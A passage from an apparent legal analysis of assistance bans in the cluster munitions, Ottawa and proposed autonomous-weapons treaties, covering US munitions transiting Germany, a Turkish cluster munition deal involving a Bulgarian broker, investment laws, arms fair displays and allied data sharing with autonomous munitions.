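The evidence for storage is stronger than the evidence for shipment. A spokesperson for the US Army in Europe and Africa confirmed in writing that both types were at Miesau. Human Rights Watch cites ARD's own reporting for the shipments, while the Cluster Munition Coalition told the parties that the Army spokesperson had confirmed those too. A Pentagon spokesman, Charlie Dietz, declined to discuss the movement of munitions but did not deny the report. His response and the written confirmation of the stocks make the account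 credible, but the number of shells remains unknown.

Section 18a of Germany's War Weapons Control Act bans storing or transporting cluster munitions or anti-personnel mines, including moving them into, out of or through the country. It makes no general exception for allies. The ban is harder to enforce against American soldiers, because NATO's 1951 agreement gives the United States the first right to prosecute them for acts on duty. A German railway worker or haulier who knowingly moved these weapons would not have that protection.

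Germany's defence minister and other officials told ARD that they could not confirm that American cluster munitions were on bases in Germany, and that they did not know whether any had crossed German territory or airspace. But the US Army spokesperson said that the German armed forces receive "documentation of the contents of the shipments" that leave Miesau.

If the documents named the type of shell, the ministers' ignorance is a weak defence for Germany, because the armed forces' knowledge counts as the state's. It is harder to show that Germany knew if the documents gave only weights and hazard classes. Even then, Germany knew from July 2023 that the United States was sending 155-millimetre cluster shells to Ukraine and that a large American ammunition depot in Germany was on the route, so officials who never asked what was in the trucks came close to wilful blindness.

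**Whether Germany broke the convention.** The answer differs for each of the possible breaches:

- **Stockpiling.** Germany did not own or guard the shells, so it did not stockpile them itself.
- **Destruction.** The shells were arguably under German jurisdiction but not under German control, and Article 3 requires both. Human Rights Watch, which wants Germany to have the stocks removed, accepts that the status-of-forces arrangements seem permissive on this point.
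- **Transfer.** The United States transferred the shells to Ukraine. Germany never held title to them.
- **Assistance.** Germany let the United States store the shells and send them over German roads or railways to a new owner. The link to the transfer was direct, and the help was significant even if the Americans could have found another route.

Assistance is therefore the only serious charge, and it depends on what Germany knew and how Article 21 is read. On the permissive reading, Germany can say that it was cooperating with a non-party and did not "itself" transfer anything. That defence fits badly with Germany's record, because the campaign counts it among the states that say Article 21 does not excuse assistance. On Ireland's approach, letting a convoy pass while knowing what it carries is deliberate help, so Germany probably breached the convention if its forces knew.

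Germany's best defence is that it made no decision about these shells. Its agreements with the United States date from the Cold War and give American forces a general right to use their depots and move supplies. A state that keeps an old agreement in force does less to assist than one that approves each convoy. The defence is weaker, however, because Norway and Britain had persuaded the Americans to withdraw their cluster munitions 14 years earlier.

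The affair also led the campaign's researchers to remove Germany in 2024 from their list of states that considered transit and foreign stockpiles forbidden, which shrank from 35 states to 34. They had listed Germany for a decade, inferring its position from the German law because Germany had never made a statement on the subject. At that year's meeting of the parties, the Cluster Munition Coalition asked Germany to clarify its position. The Coalition's 2025 report recorded no new statement on the subject from any government.

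The removal exposes a weakness in the list. A law that bans moving cluster munitions is good evidence of what a state expects of its own citizens and companies, but weaker evidence of what it will tell an ally with a depot. Other states may be on the list for similar reasons, and this will not become clear until an ally wants to move cluster munitions.

### Türkiye, Ukraine and a Bulgarian company

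On 3 August 2026, the US State Department notified Congress that Türkiye wanted to send Ukraine American-made weapons from its own stocks. Türkiye needed American consent because the United States had supplied the weapons. The Congressional Record (2026) published the notices three days later. They list 12 rocket launchers and three kinds of cluster munition. The numbers of submunitions come from Bianet's *Turkey plans to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, US Congress records show*.

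| Munition | Number | Submunitions in each | Total submunitions | Is the Bulgarian company named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M39 ATACMS missile | 70 | 950 | 66,500 | No |
| M26 rocket | 2,524 | 644 | 1,625,456 | Yes |
| M509A1 203 mm shell | 47,000 | 180 | 8,460,000 | Yes |
| All three | 49,594 | | 10,151,956 | |

Türkiye, Ukraine and the United States are all non-parties, so the convention does not forbid them from going ahead. However, Türkiye had told the convention's meetings in 2023 and 2024 that it had transferred no cluster munitions since 2005, and in 2023 it added that it did not intend to do so in future. That was a policy statement, not a legal commitment, and it shows how little a non-party's assurances can be relied on once its interests change.

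The rockets and shells were to reach Ukraine "via" six companies, three Turkish, two American and one Bulgarian, VTIC International Ltd. Bulgaria is a party. It destroyed the last of its own stockpile in 2023 and is one of the 34 states that consider transit forbidden. The notice does not explain what the Bulgarian company would do, and Bulgaria's legal position depends on its role:

- **The company buys the munitions and brings them through Bulgaria.** They would enter Bulgarian territory under new ownership and then leave for Ukraine, so each step could be a transfer in the full sense. Bulgaria would have to stop it.
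- **The company arranges transport, and the munitions cross Bulgaria while Türkiye still owns them.** This is transit. By its own declared view, Bulgaria would have to refuse.
- **The company only brokers the sale from an office in Sofia, and the munitions never enter Bulgaria.** Nothing moves into or out of Bulgarian territory, so Bulgaria is not the place of a transfer. The company would still be helping Türkiye to make one.

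A private company's acts are not automatically acts of the state, but Article 9 requires Bulgaria to prevent and punish prohibited activities by people under its jurisdiction. Arms brokers in the European Union also generally need a government licence, and if Bulgarian officials license the deal, the state itself assists the transfer. Article 21 would be a doubtful defence even on the permissive reading, because a private firm's commercial sale is not obviously "military cooperation" between Bulgaria and another state.

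A truck going overland from Türkiye to Ukraine has to cross Bulgaria, a party, or take a long detour through Greece, a non-party, and then Albania or North Macedonia, both parties. A ship can cross the Black Sea to Romania, a non-party, without entering Bulgarian waters. The sellers could therefore avoid transit through a party by using the sea route, although using the Bulgarian company as a broker would still raise the question of assistance.

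Bulgarian politics are unlikely to settle the matter. In June 2026, Prime Minister Rumen Radev's government banned state arms supplies to Ukraine, but the ban does not cover commercial exports, according to DW's *Why is Bulgaria banning arms supplies to Ukraine?* (2026). Bulgarian National Radio's *Denkov to "Sky News"* reports that an earlier prime minister, Nikolai Denkov, was asked in an interview about American cluster munitions for Ukraine and acknowledged that treaties matter in wartime, but put military success first.

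Congress had 15 days to block the transfer. Both chambers were in recess (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukraine purchases 70 ATACMS missiles from Türkiye*, 2026), and the period ended without a formal objection. On 15 August, Russia's foreign ministry demanded explanations from Washington and Ankara and warned of "serious harm" to relations with both, according to The Moscow Times (2026).

At the end of August, the deal was still being negotiated, according to Ukraine's ambassador in Ankara (Nazli, 2026, *Ankara ‘incompetence’ exposes sensitive US arms sale to Ukraine*). Unnamed Turkish officials had denied that the two state-owned companies in the notices were involved. American consent did not mean that the munitions had moved, and headlines announcing that Ukraine had already bought them were premature.

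According to the same article, the public learned of the plan because the deal was not split up. Sellers of sensitive weapons often divide a deal into batches small enough to avoid having to notify Congress, and Turkish sources blamed incompetence for the failure to do so here. The threshold for notification is an original purchase value of $14 million, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine buys 70 ATACMS missiles, other US weapons from Turkey*. The two notices valued this package at about $284 million. A party that relies on American disclosures to learn what is crossing its territory will therefore miss smaller shipments.

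Two earlier cases were similar. Turkish-made cluster shells turned up in Ukraine in 2023, and import records listed the shipper as Romtehnica, a trading company owned by Romania's defence ministry (Defense One, 2023). Romania is not a party to the convention, so it was not bound by its rules. More recently, Greece planned to send cluster munitions to Ukraine through the Czech Republic, according to press reports summarised in Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). The Czech Republic is a party and another of the 34 states that reject transit. The campaign's researchers could not confirm the delivery.

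The campaign group Mines Action Canada (2026) states that no party has made a confirmed transfer of cluster munitions since joining. The claim is accurate, partly because the definition of transfer is narrow. It does not cover shells that an ally drives across Germany, and it would not cover shells that a Bulgarian broker sells without handling them.

### American landmines for Ukraine

In November 2024, the Biden administration announced that it would also give Ukraine anti-personnel mines, and included more in an aid package that December. It described them as "non-persistent", because they need a battery to explode and the battery runs down within days or weeks. The Ottawa convention makes no exception for such mines.

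The United States did not publish the route the mines took to Ukraine, but almost any route would have involved a party to the Ottawa convention. At the time, every country bordering Ukraine except Russia was a party, including Poland, Slovakia, Hungary, Romania and Moldova. If the mines went by road or rail, at least one party let them through, knowingly or not. A ship bound for a Ukrainian port would have had to pass through the Turkish straits, and Türkiye is also a party.

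Such a party would be in a worse legal position than Germany was with the cluster shells at Miesau. The Ottawa convention has no equivalent of Article 21, so a transit state cannot claim that a special rule on military cooperation overrides the assistance ban. Ukraine was also a party to the convention and had not yet announced its disputed suspension, so it broke the convention by acquiring the mines. A state that knowingly let the mines pass could therefore be responsible under the general rule on complicity in Article 16, as well as under the assistance ban.

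The transit state's defence would again depend on what it knew. The announcements were public, so no government on the route could claim not to know that American mines were going to Ukraine. A government could still claim not to know which military trains and trucks carried them, and that may have been true for a country that handled thousands of aid shipments. Checking every shipment would have slowed lawful deliveries, but the transit state could have asked the United States to keep mines off its territory, which would have been much easier.

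Poland's withdrawal on 20 February 2026 means that American mines can now be shipped to a Polish port and taken by road to Ukraine without crossing the land of any party. The ship would still pass through Danish or Swedish waters to reach the Baltic, but neither country has the right to stop it there.

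## Helping a non-party produce: investment, parts and arms fairs

A bank in a state party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions can help a foreign company make these weapons by lending it money, even if the weapons never enter the bank's country. A factory in the same state might sell the company fuzes, or an arms fair there might rent it a stand. The convention bans production and assistance with it, but does not mention investment, components or advertising.

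### Is financing a producer assistance?

*Worldwide investments in cluster munitions*, by the campaign group Stop Explosive Investments, calls financing a producer "a clear form of assisting with production", which Article 1 forbids. It adds that no bank is known to finance cluster munitions projects specifically. Producers take out general loans and spend the money as they choose, so a ban limited to loans for the weapon itself would stop very little financing.

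According to the Cluster Munition Coalition, a few parties, including Germany, Japan and Sweden, say the convention does not prohibit investment in production. Japan's own 2008 proposal would have kept the ban on helping to produce the weapon, so its position makes sense only if investing in a company does not count as helping it.

Investing in a company that makes cluster munitions sometimes helps it produce them. A loan gives the company money to spend, as does buying its newly issued shares or bonds. Someone who buys existing shares on a stock exchange pays the previous owner, not the company, although steady demand for its shares makes it easier for the company to raise money later. If assistance requires knowledge and a direct link to the prohibited act, a large loan to a company that mainly makes cluster munitions should count, but a pension fund's purchase of a few existing shares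 in an aircraft manufacturer with a small munitions division probably should not. Governments can still ban such purchases, but the Convention on Cluster Munitions is a weak basis for saying they must.

A state may itself be breaching the convention if its pension fund buys shares in a company that makes the banned weapons. A private bank's loan is not an act of the state, but Article 9 requires a government that regards financing as assistance to regulate its banks as well as its own funds.

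The Cluster Munition Coalition counts 11 parties with laws that explicitly ban investment in cluster munitions (the secretariat of the Convention on Cluster Munitions counted 12 in April 2026). It also counts at least 38 parties and signatories that have said they regard investment in production as prohibited assistance. None of the Coalition's 11 is among its 38, so 49 states have either banned such investment by law or said they consider it prohibited. That is about two-fifths of the 124 parties and signatories, less than the majority the Coalition claimed in 2024.

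The 38 states do not all mean the same thing by investment. British ministers told Parliament in December 2009 that the ban would cover direct funding of the weapons but not indirect financing. Australia is also on the list, but its criminal law punishes only people who intend to assist, so a fund manager who bought a producer's shares purely for profit would probably not commit an offence.

A state's position on joint operations does not determine its position on investment. Australia, Britain and Canada read Article 21 permissively, yet all three are among the 38 states that consider investment banned. These positions are consistent, because Article 21 covers military cooperation, not a pension fund's share purchases. Germany and Sweden are strict about joint operations but reject the ban on investment.

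The parties' five-year plans have avoided settling whether the convention already bans investment in producers. The 2015 plan said that states "may wish to consider" laws against such investment, and the 2021 plan encouraged these laws. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' July 2026 draft of the next plan again encouraged parties only to consider them, though it extended the idea to makers of key components and proposed counting the parties that had legislated. If the parties agreed that the convention already bans investment, they would have reason to remind each other of that duty instead of presenting such laws as optional.

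### Three laws compared

Belgium passed the first investment ban in March 2007, before the convention existed. Ireland followed in 2008 and New Zealand in 2009. The three laws work differently.

| | Belgium | Ireland | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Everyone | Those who invest central government money | Everyone |
| Indirect holdings | Banned if the fund is on a government list | Banned if the money is likely to reach a producer | No separate rule |
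| What the investor must know | The list was meant to give notice | Whether there is a "significant probability" of investing in a producer | That the money will go to development or production, unless that is the intention |
| Index products | Funds that track an index are exempt | Derivatives based on an index are exempt | No exemption |
| Maximum prison sentence | Five years | None for investment | Seven years |

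New Zealand's ban is less strict than it looks because it requires proof that the lender knew its money would pay for cluster munitions. Producers usually borrow for general purposes, so this can seldom be proved. The Belgian and Irish laws avoid the problem by applying a test based on whether the company makes the weapons, not on how it used a particular sum.

Belgium's law has other gaps. It covers loans, bank guarantees and securities that an investor buys "for own account", which appears to leave out shares a bank buys for its clients. A bank may also finance a specific project of a banned company if the company confirms in writing that the project has nothing to do with the weapons. Stop Explosive Investments objects that the company can then move its other money to munitions. If a bank lends a producer €50 million for a truck factory, the producer can use the €50 million it had set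 aside for the factory to make shells.

The exemptions for index products are a larger gap. An index fund holds the shares on a published list, such as a country's 500 largest companies, so its manager does not choose them individually. Lawmakers may have wanted to spare managers from departing from the index. The exemptions are mostly for convenience, because a fund can track an index that leaves out producers of prohibited weapons.

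Ireland's law binds only the state, but it gives investors some leverage over companies. A public fund that finds it owns shares in a producer can keep them, rather than sell them at once, if it satisfies itself that the company intends to stop making the weapons. The law sets no deadline for the company to stop and creates no body to check that it does.

Italy shows why a general ban on assistance may not be enough. Under a 2011 law, anyone who "financially assists" cluster munitions production faces three to twelve years in prison, but the law does not specify whether this covers ordinary investment in a producer. Italian campaigners wanted a separate, more detailed law. The Chamber of Deputies voted for one in October 2017, but the president asked for changes to the penalties, and the law was not enacted until 2021. It is the only one of the 11 laws passed after 2015.

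The European Union has no general ban on investing in cluster munitions producers. In June 2025, to attract more private money to defence companies, the European Commission rewrote an exclusion in its rules for climate benchmarks, the indexes that some green funds follow. The rules had excluded companies involved in "controversial weapons", a vague term that made some investors wary of the whole industry. The new wording excludes those involved in "prohibited weapons", meaning anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions, and biological and chemical weapons, so cluster munitions producers remain excluded.

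### How a fund finds out which companies make the weapons

The simplest way to identify producers would be an official list. Belgium's law required the government to publish one within about a year, naming producers, companies that own more than half of a producer, and funds that invest in either. By 2018, more than ten years later, the government had not published it. Ireland's law requires "due diligence" before public money goes into a fund but sets no criteria for deciding which companies are producers.

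Investors therefore depend mostly on research by campaigners and on asking companies directly. Answers can go out of date quickly. Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms company, bought Israel Military Industries, a cluster munitions manufacturer, in late 2018. In October 2020 it told PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, that it had stopped making, selling and delivering the M999, an artillery munition that came with the purchase, and all other munitions prohibited by the convention.

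Secrecy is harder to overcome. In June 2025 South Korea's defence ministry confirmed that "a defense contractor did produce cluster munitions in 2024" but refused to disclose the types. A fund that holds shares in several South Korean arms companies cannot tell from that answer which company made them.

### Producers that stopped and production that returned

The best evidence that investors can influence producers comes from Singapore. Singapore Technologies Engineering, the country's only manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced in 2015 that it would no longer make them. Its president, Tan Pheng Hock, wrote to PAX that "the investment community" often asked about the company's position, and that this was part of the reason for the decision. He had some interest in presenting the company as responsible, but companies rarely acknowledge in writing that investors influenced a decision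 to stop making a product.

The Coalition also believes that questions from financial institutions helped persuade Elbit and the American companies Lockheed Martin, Orbital ATK and Textron to stop. This is less clear for Textron, the last American manufacturer. It ended production in 2016, nine years after the US government last budgeted money for new cluster munitions, and the lack of new US funding may explain the decision just as well as investor pressure does.

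A company's withdrawal does not bind its government. Singapore and the United States are still on the campaign's list of producers because neither has promised not to make the weapons again. The list grew to 18 countries in 2026, when researchers added Ukraine on evidence that it had tested a missile with a cluster warhead in 2019. Handicap International reports evidence of new production in nine countries (China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Poland, Romania, Russia and South Korea), up from four a year earlier. Better information may account for some of the increase. Divestment has little chance of working in North Korea or Myanmar, where arms makers do not depend on foreign shareholders.

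Israel is the clearest case of cluster munition production resuming. After Elbit stopped making them, the country had no known manufacturer. The US Army then approved the Israeli-designed M999 to replace its older cluster shells and renamed it the XM1208. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions and deliver them to the United States. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) contrasts this contract with the 2020 announcement that production had ended.

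Humanity & Inclusion's *HI Joins 36 Organizations to Urge the US to Stop the Purchase* (2026) identifies the supplier as Tomer, a company owned by the Israeli government, and puts the order's reported value at $210 million. The order is apparently for the XM1208. If so, a state-owned company has taken up a weapon that investors may have helped push out of a company with public shareholders. Tomer has no private shareholders who could sell their shares in protest, although it may still need banks and outside suppliers.

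The XM1208 carries nine submunitions, just below the convention's threshold of ten, but it falls outside the ban only if each submunition also meets the treaty's other conditions, such as being able to detect and engage a single target. The Coalition describes the M999 as an antipersonnel munition, which suggests that it does not seek out single targets. Elbit itself grouped the M999 with munitions that the convention prohibits.

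Israel and the United States are non-parties, so the convention does not forbid the contract, but it does restrict what companies in party states may contribute. Human Rights Watch's *US Cluster Munitions Plan a Deadly Regression* (2026) argues that renewed American investment weakens the stigma attached to the weapons. This could reduce the pressure on companies, since many investors avoid cluster munitions because of the weapons' reputation rather than a legal ban on investing.

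Divestment seems to work best on companies that sell many other products and need outside investors, because they can give up cluster munitions at little cost. Divestment has not stopped governments that want the weapons from finding another manufacturer.

### Parts that go into the weapon

The convention does not list components among the things a party may not make. Unless a part is itself an explosive submunition, a company that supplies it usually breaches the convention only by assisting whoever assembles the weapon, so the link between the part and the weapon is important.

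Ireland's investment law covers components "specifically designed" for prohibited munitions, such as the rocket motor that Orbital ATK made only for the CBU-105, an American cluster bomb. Its maker could not plausibly say that it expected the customer to use the motor for anything else. Steel, explosives and standard electronics are harder to judge, because a supplier may not know which product they will go into. Belgium's law does not mention components, so a Belgian bank could argue that it may finance a company that makes only the fuzes.

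A company in a party state that sold Tomer a specially designed part for the American order would be assisting production, and its government would have to stop the sale. The same would apply to a supplier of general-purpose steel only if it knew what Tomer intended to make. Some producers have accepted that the ban should extend to components. Singapore Technologies Engineering's pledge covers "any related key components", and the Romanian company AEROTEH told researchers in 2023 that it would not make components for cluster munitions.

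### Advertising the weapons in Paris

In June 2024, companies from India and South Korea promoted cluster munitions at Eurosatory, a large arms fair in Paris. The Indian stand had promotional material for SMPP Ammunition artillery shells containing submunitions. The South Korean stand displayed submunitions, artillery shells and rocket warheads. France is a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, while India and South Korea are not.

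Amnesty International's French section alerted the organisers, who closed the stands, according to posts by the Omega Research Foundation, a British group that monitors the arms trade. The Coalition does not mention any prosecution or other action by the French state in its account. Offences involving cluster munitions carry up to ten years in prison and a fine of €150,000 under French law.

Landmine Monitor says that both the convention and French law prohibit promoting the weapons on French territory. Neither mentions advertising by name, but the French law bans selling and brokering cluster munitions, and assisting or encouraging others to do what it forbids. A company that displays shells to attract buyers is at least trying to arrange a sale, and an organiser that knowingly rents it the space is helping. The case against an organiser that did not know what was on the stand is much weaker,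 so checks before the fair opens are important.

Similar material reappeared at the next Eurosatory, in June 2026. Omega Research Foundation's *Omega monitoring at Eurosatory highlights prohibited equipment and emerging risks* (2026) reports that Omega and Amnesty found a model of a cluster munition fuze on the stand of the South Korean company Poongsan. SMPP, whose shells the Indian stand had promoted two years earlier, listed 155-millimetre cargo ammunition in its catalogue. The organisers had the model fuze removed, the fuze pages cut from Poongsan's catalogues, and SMPP's catalogue withdrawn.

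Amnesty had already found the same model of Poongsan fuze, the PF500A, at the Paris Airshow in 2025. That fair's organisers had accepted that it was a cluster munition component and should not have been in a catalogue there. A year later the company brought it to a different fair in the same city. Removing items during an event evidently did not deter the exhibitors much.

The 2026 fair also showed that France can control displays closely when it chooses to. The government had limited Israeli companies to air and missile defence equipment, and the organisers shut 12 Israeli stands to enforce its decisions, according to Al-Monitor's *France shuts down dozen Israeli stands defence trade show* (2026). Israel's defence ministry said the companies had met the French conditions. According to the Omega Research Foundation, the organisers found offensive systems on several smaller Israeli stands,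 but outside monitors had to point out the cluster munition fuze and ammunition. France could require every exhibitor to submit its catalogue and a list of display items before the fair opens, and could ban companies that have already broken the rules.

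## Autonomous weapons: fighting beside an ally that uses a banned system

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. No treaty bans these weapons as a class, so no assistance ban covers them. If a treaty banned both the weapons and assistance with them, its members would have to decide far more often than they do with cluster munitions whether their support for an ally counted as prohibited assistance, because allied forces share sensor data, target lists and command networks all the time.

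### Where the talks stand

Governments mainly discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers. It has 128 parties, including the United States and Russia, and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. On 4 September 2026 its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) adopted elements for a future instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

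The CCW's Review Conference took up the report in Geneva in November. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and reportedly also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 on the last morning, 21 November, both phrases had been removed, and the conference settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts have until the end of 2028, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), and states will decide on the legal form only after the drafting.

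The loss of the word "prohibitions" matters for assistance, because an assistance ban would have nothing to cover in an instrument that prohibited nothing.

Supporters of a treaty have other routes. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had already suggested in August that states could make a formal proposal under the CCW if consensus failed. The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, held informal consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025, but these produced no treaty text and therefore no assistance clause. Governments have also negotiated outside the CCW before, agreeing the Ottawa and cluster munitions conventions after talks inside it disappointed them.

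### What the drafts contain on assistance

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of 18 December 2025, does not ban assistance and has no clause on non-parties. Two provisions come close to an assistance ban. States "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and they must "prevent and suppress violations of international law" by people or on territory under their jurisdiction. Neither provision covers data sharing. The duty to suppress violations resembles Article 9 of the cluster munitions convention, but an ally outside the treaty would not violate international law by using an autonomous weapon in an otherwise lawful attack.

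The paragraph on manufacture and transfer, apparently number 34 in the 2026 draft, caused much argument at the experts' final session. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records Ukraine asking whether the paragraph was equivalent to the "never under any circumstances" duty in other weapons treaties and, if so, requesting the same wording. The chemical, landmine and cluster munitions treaties all place their assistance bans under those words, so adopting them would have given negotiators an obvious place to add an assistance ban. Australia accepted the paragraph on the basis that later negotiations would set out exceptions, including for countermeasures. Japan agreed with the paragraph's purpose but wanted more discussion of how to apply it to autonomous weapons.

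In that part of the session, a lawyer for IHLYI, an observer group, came closest to the subject by saying that individuals should answer for "assisting, facilitating, aiding, abetting" the misuse of such weapons. This concerns criminal trials and would not stop a government from helping an ally whose conduct was legal.

The adopted report does not seem to go further. The expert group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised it for delegates preparing the Review Conference, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He listed a description of the weapons, the relevant humanitarian law and prohibitions, human control, risk reduction, and accountability, but mentioned neither assistance nor non-parties. None of the CCW's five protocols contains a ban on assistance, so one would be new to the treaty.

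### What the treaty's supporters propose

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed two additions to the experts' text. One would ban developing and using systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The other would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The ICRC argues that a civilian bus carrying soldiers may be a lawful target but become an ordinary bus again before the weapon strikes, whereas a tank's status does not change in this way.

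The proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people covers only their development and use. The ICRC warns that these weapons could spread to armed groups and police forces, but its two additions would not forbid a party from helping an ally use them.

In 2020, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic outlined a treaty based on a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. It would ban systems that by their nature cannot meet that standard and regulate the others. Both organisations hold that the assistance ban in the cluster munitions convention applies fully during joint operations, so they would probably want the same in this treaty. Their immediate aim is to start negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the September report as incomplete but a sufficient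 foundation.

Stop Killer Robots also focuses on legal force. In *Box IV* (2026), its March statement to the experts, it asked them to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" from a list of precautions, so that the precautions could themselves become legal duties.

Many governments want a treaty too. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol in November. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts the supporters halfway through the conference, though JURIST says the 98 include states that are only open to negotiating one. In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement for 42 countries calling an earlier draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations", and by September 2026 Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted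 more than 70 in favour of negotiating from the experts' work. Most supporters were evidently willing to start without an assistance ban. They do not necessarily oppose one, but it will be harder to add later if the starting text omits it.

### Objections from allies

Because the drafts contain no assistance clause, governments have had little reason to argue directly about joint operations. The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Britain called in September for a way forward that could "command broad support" within the CCW. Türkiye, another NATO member, went further, saying the experts' work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

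Türkiye also set out conditions for joining the consensus. According to the United Nations transcript, it said that references to human control should not require constant direct control of a weapon, and that nothing in the report should oblige states to share source code or training data. The second condition would make an assistance ban difficult to apply, because a party cannot easily find out whether an ally's weapon attacks people without approval if the ally will not show it the software.

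The main objection from American allies is likely to be the one raised in the cluster munitions talks, that their soldiers might be prosecuted for ordinary work with American forces. The objection is stronger for autonomous weapons because a shared network carries missile warnings and the positions of friendly troops as well as possible targets, so a treaty party that disconnected would endanger its own soldiers. A government could reasonably ask for a rule that lets its forces stay connected. It would have a weaker case for a rule that lets them pass on target data regardless of how the ally uses it, because network managers can restrict who receives a particular feed.

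The choice of forum will affect how much influence such objections have. The United States had to lobby from outside the cluster munitions talks, but it has a seat and a veto in the CCW, so a strict assistance ban is unlikely to be adopted there. A treaty negotiated elsewhere could include one, but the United States and Russia would then probably stay out, and states that joined would again have to deal with allies outside the treaty.

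### Why software is harder than a shell

An American M864 artillery shell contains submunitions however its owner plans to use it, and a loading plan can show that an aircraft or battery has cluster munitions. An autonomous function, however, may be only a setting. A software update could let a munition that requires an operator's approval for each target attack without it, and the munition would look the same. Some designs could also switch to autonomous attack when jamming cuts the radio link, so even the ally would not know at launch whether a person would approve the strike.

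A system fits the experts' description of these weapons, in paragraph 25 of their report, if it is "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without human intervention. The United Nations transcript shows that, before the group adopted the text, the chair recorded that a system's purpose and primary function do not matter. A missile with an unused autonomous mode therefore fits the description even while a person approves every shot.

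If a treaty bans possession as well as use, a party hosting an ally's missiles could end up with a stockpile of banned weapons on its territory after an overnight update. The update might not count as a transfer if the treaty copied the Ottawa definition, because the missiles would neither cross a border nor change owner. A ban limited to use would avoid this problem for the host, but whether a party could lawfully take part in each joint operation would depend on which mode the ally had selected.

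Whether sending an ally a target list assists an autonomous weapon may depend on what the list contains. The chair distinguished between a particular enemy formation chosen by military personnel and a class of targets from which the weapon itself chooses. A weapon clearly fits the description of an autonomous weapon only in the second case. A staff officer who sends an ally the position of one identified unit may therefore be helping with an ordinary strike, but sending a profile such as "armed men near the bridge" may help with an autonomous one.

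### One drone feed in a shared network

Suppose a new treaty forbids its parties to use weapons that select and attack people without human approval. A party flies a surveillance drone over a contested road and sends the video into a coalition network. Software on the network marks people and vehicles and distributes their positions. An ally outside the treaty has loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. One of these munitions receives a position derived from the party's video, identifies a man there as a fighter and kills him without anyone approving the attack.

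**The bare Ottawa-style ban.** The assistance ban can apply to the party even though the treaty does not bind the ally. The link is direct, because the munition used the drone's data to find the man. The case then turns on knowledge. For "assist", the party would have to know three things:

- that the munition can attack people without approval
- that the ally will have that function switched on, or is virtually certain to
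- that the drone's feed reaches the munition

A tanker crew only needs to know what the bomber is carrying. The extra conditions make a breach harder to prove, but they also give the party more ways to prevent one. It could ask the ally which munitions use its feed, or supply the feed only to weapons that require human approval.

Under the permissive reading of a clause modelled on Article 21, sharing the feed is lawful cooperation even when the party knows exactly how the ally will use it. But under Ireland's approach, the clause protects only unintended or remote help. The table shows how the party's knowledge changes the result, assuming that the feed contributed to the attack.

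| What the party knows | Bare Ottawa-style ban | Article 21 model, permissive reading | Article 21 model, Ireland's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ally owns munitions with an autonomous function | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| The ally sometimes uses the function against people elsewhere in the campaign | Probably no breach | No breach | No breach |
| The ally routinely uses it on this road, with positions from the network | Breach | No breach | Probably a breach |
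| This munition has the function on and is using this feed | Breach | No breach, unless the drone counts as part of the weapon | Breach |

Routine use on the same road is the most important case in practice. If the ally regularly attacks people there with autonomous munitions, the party can be virtually certain that its video will help with some of those attacks, even if it does not know which ones, because the network copies the same video to every member. A fuel depot is different because fuel that goes into one aircraft cannot go into another, so most of the stock supports ordinary missions.

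The exception for a drone that counts as part of the weapon comes from the wording of paragraph 25, which describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari argues that the new phrase may cover a much looser network, where one sensor finds a target, another system confirms it and a weapon somewhere else attacks. The devices that make up the weapon could then change from one strike to the next.

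If the party's drone is one of those devices, the party might itself be using part of the banned weapon, not just helping an ally use it. A clause modelled on Article 21 would not excuse that, even on the permissive reading. The chair maintained that the new wording means the same as the old. If so, it would probably not cover a drone that the munition could do without. A treaty could remove the doubt by stating that a state uses the weapon only if its forces launch it or control its attack function. Without such a definition, the governments that most want protection for joint operations might have a clause that does not cover the network they were worried about.

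If jamming has cut the operators' link and the party's commander asks the ally to let the munitions continue autonomously, the request counts as encouragement under the bare ban. The permissive reading would allow the request as long as the ally controls the setting, but a duty to discourage use, like the one in Article 21(2), would weigh against it.

The party can also learn more during an operation. Networks usually log which systems receive a feed, so the party might learn from a log the next morning that an autonomous munition had used the drone's video. An unread log does not prove that anyone knew, but a government that has credible reports of such attacks and tells its staff not to check comes close to wilful blindness. Once the party has read the log, it can no longer claim that it did not foresee the next strike on that road. It would have to restrict the feed or obtain a credible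 assurance that a person will approve each attack.

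## Bans on developing dangerous AI: which help to outsiders to forbid

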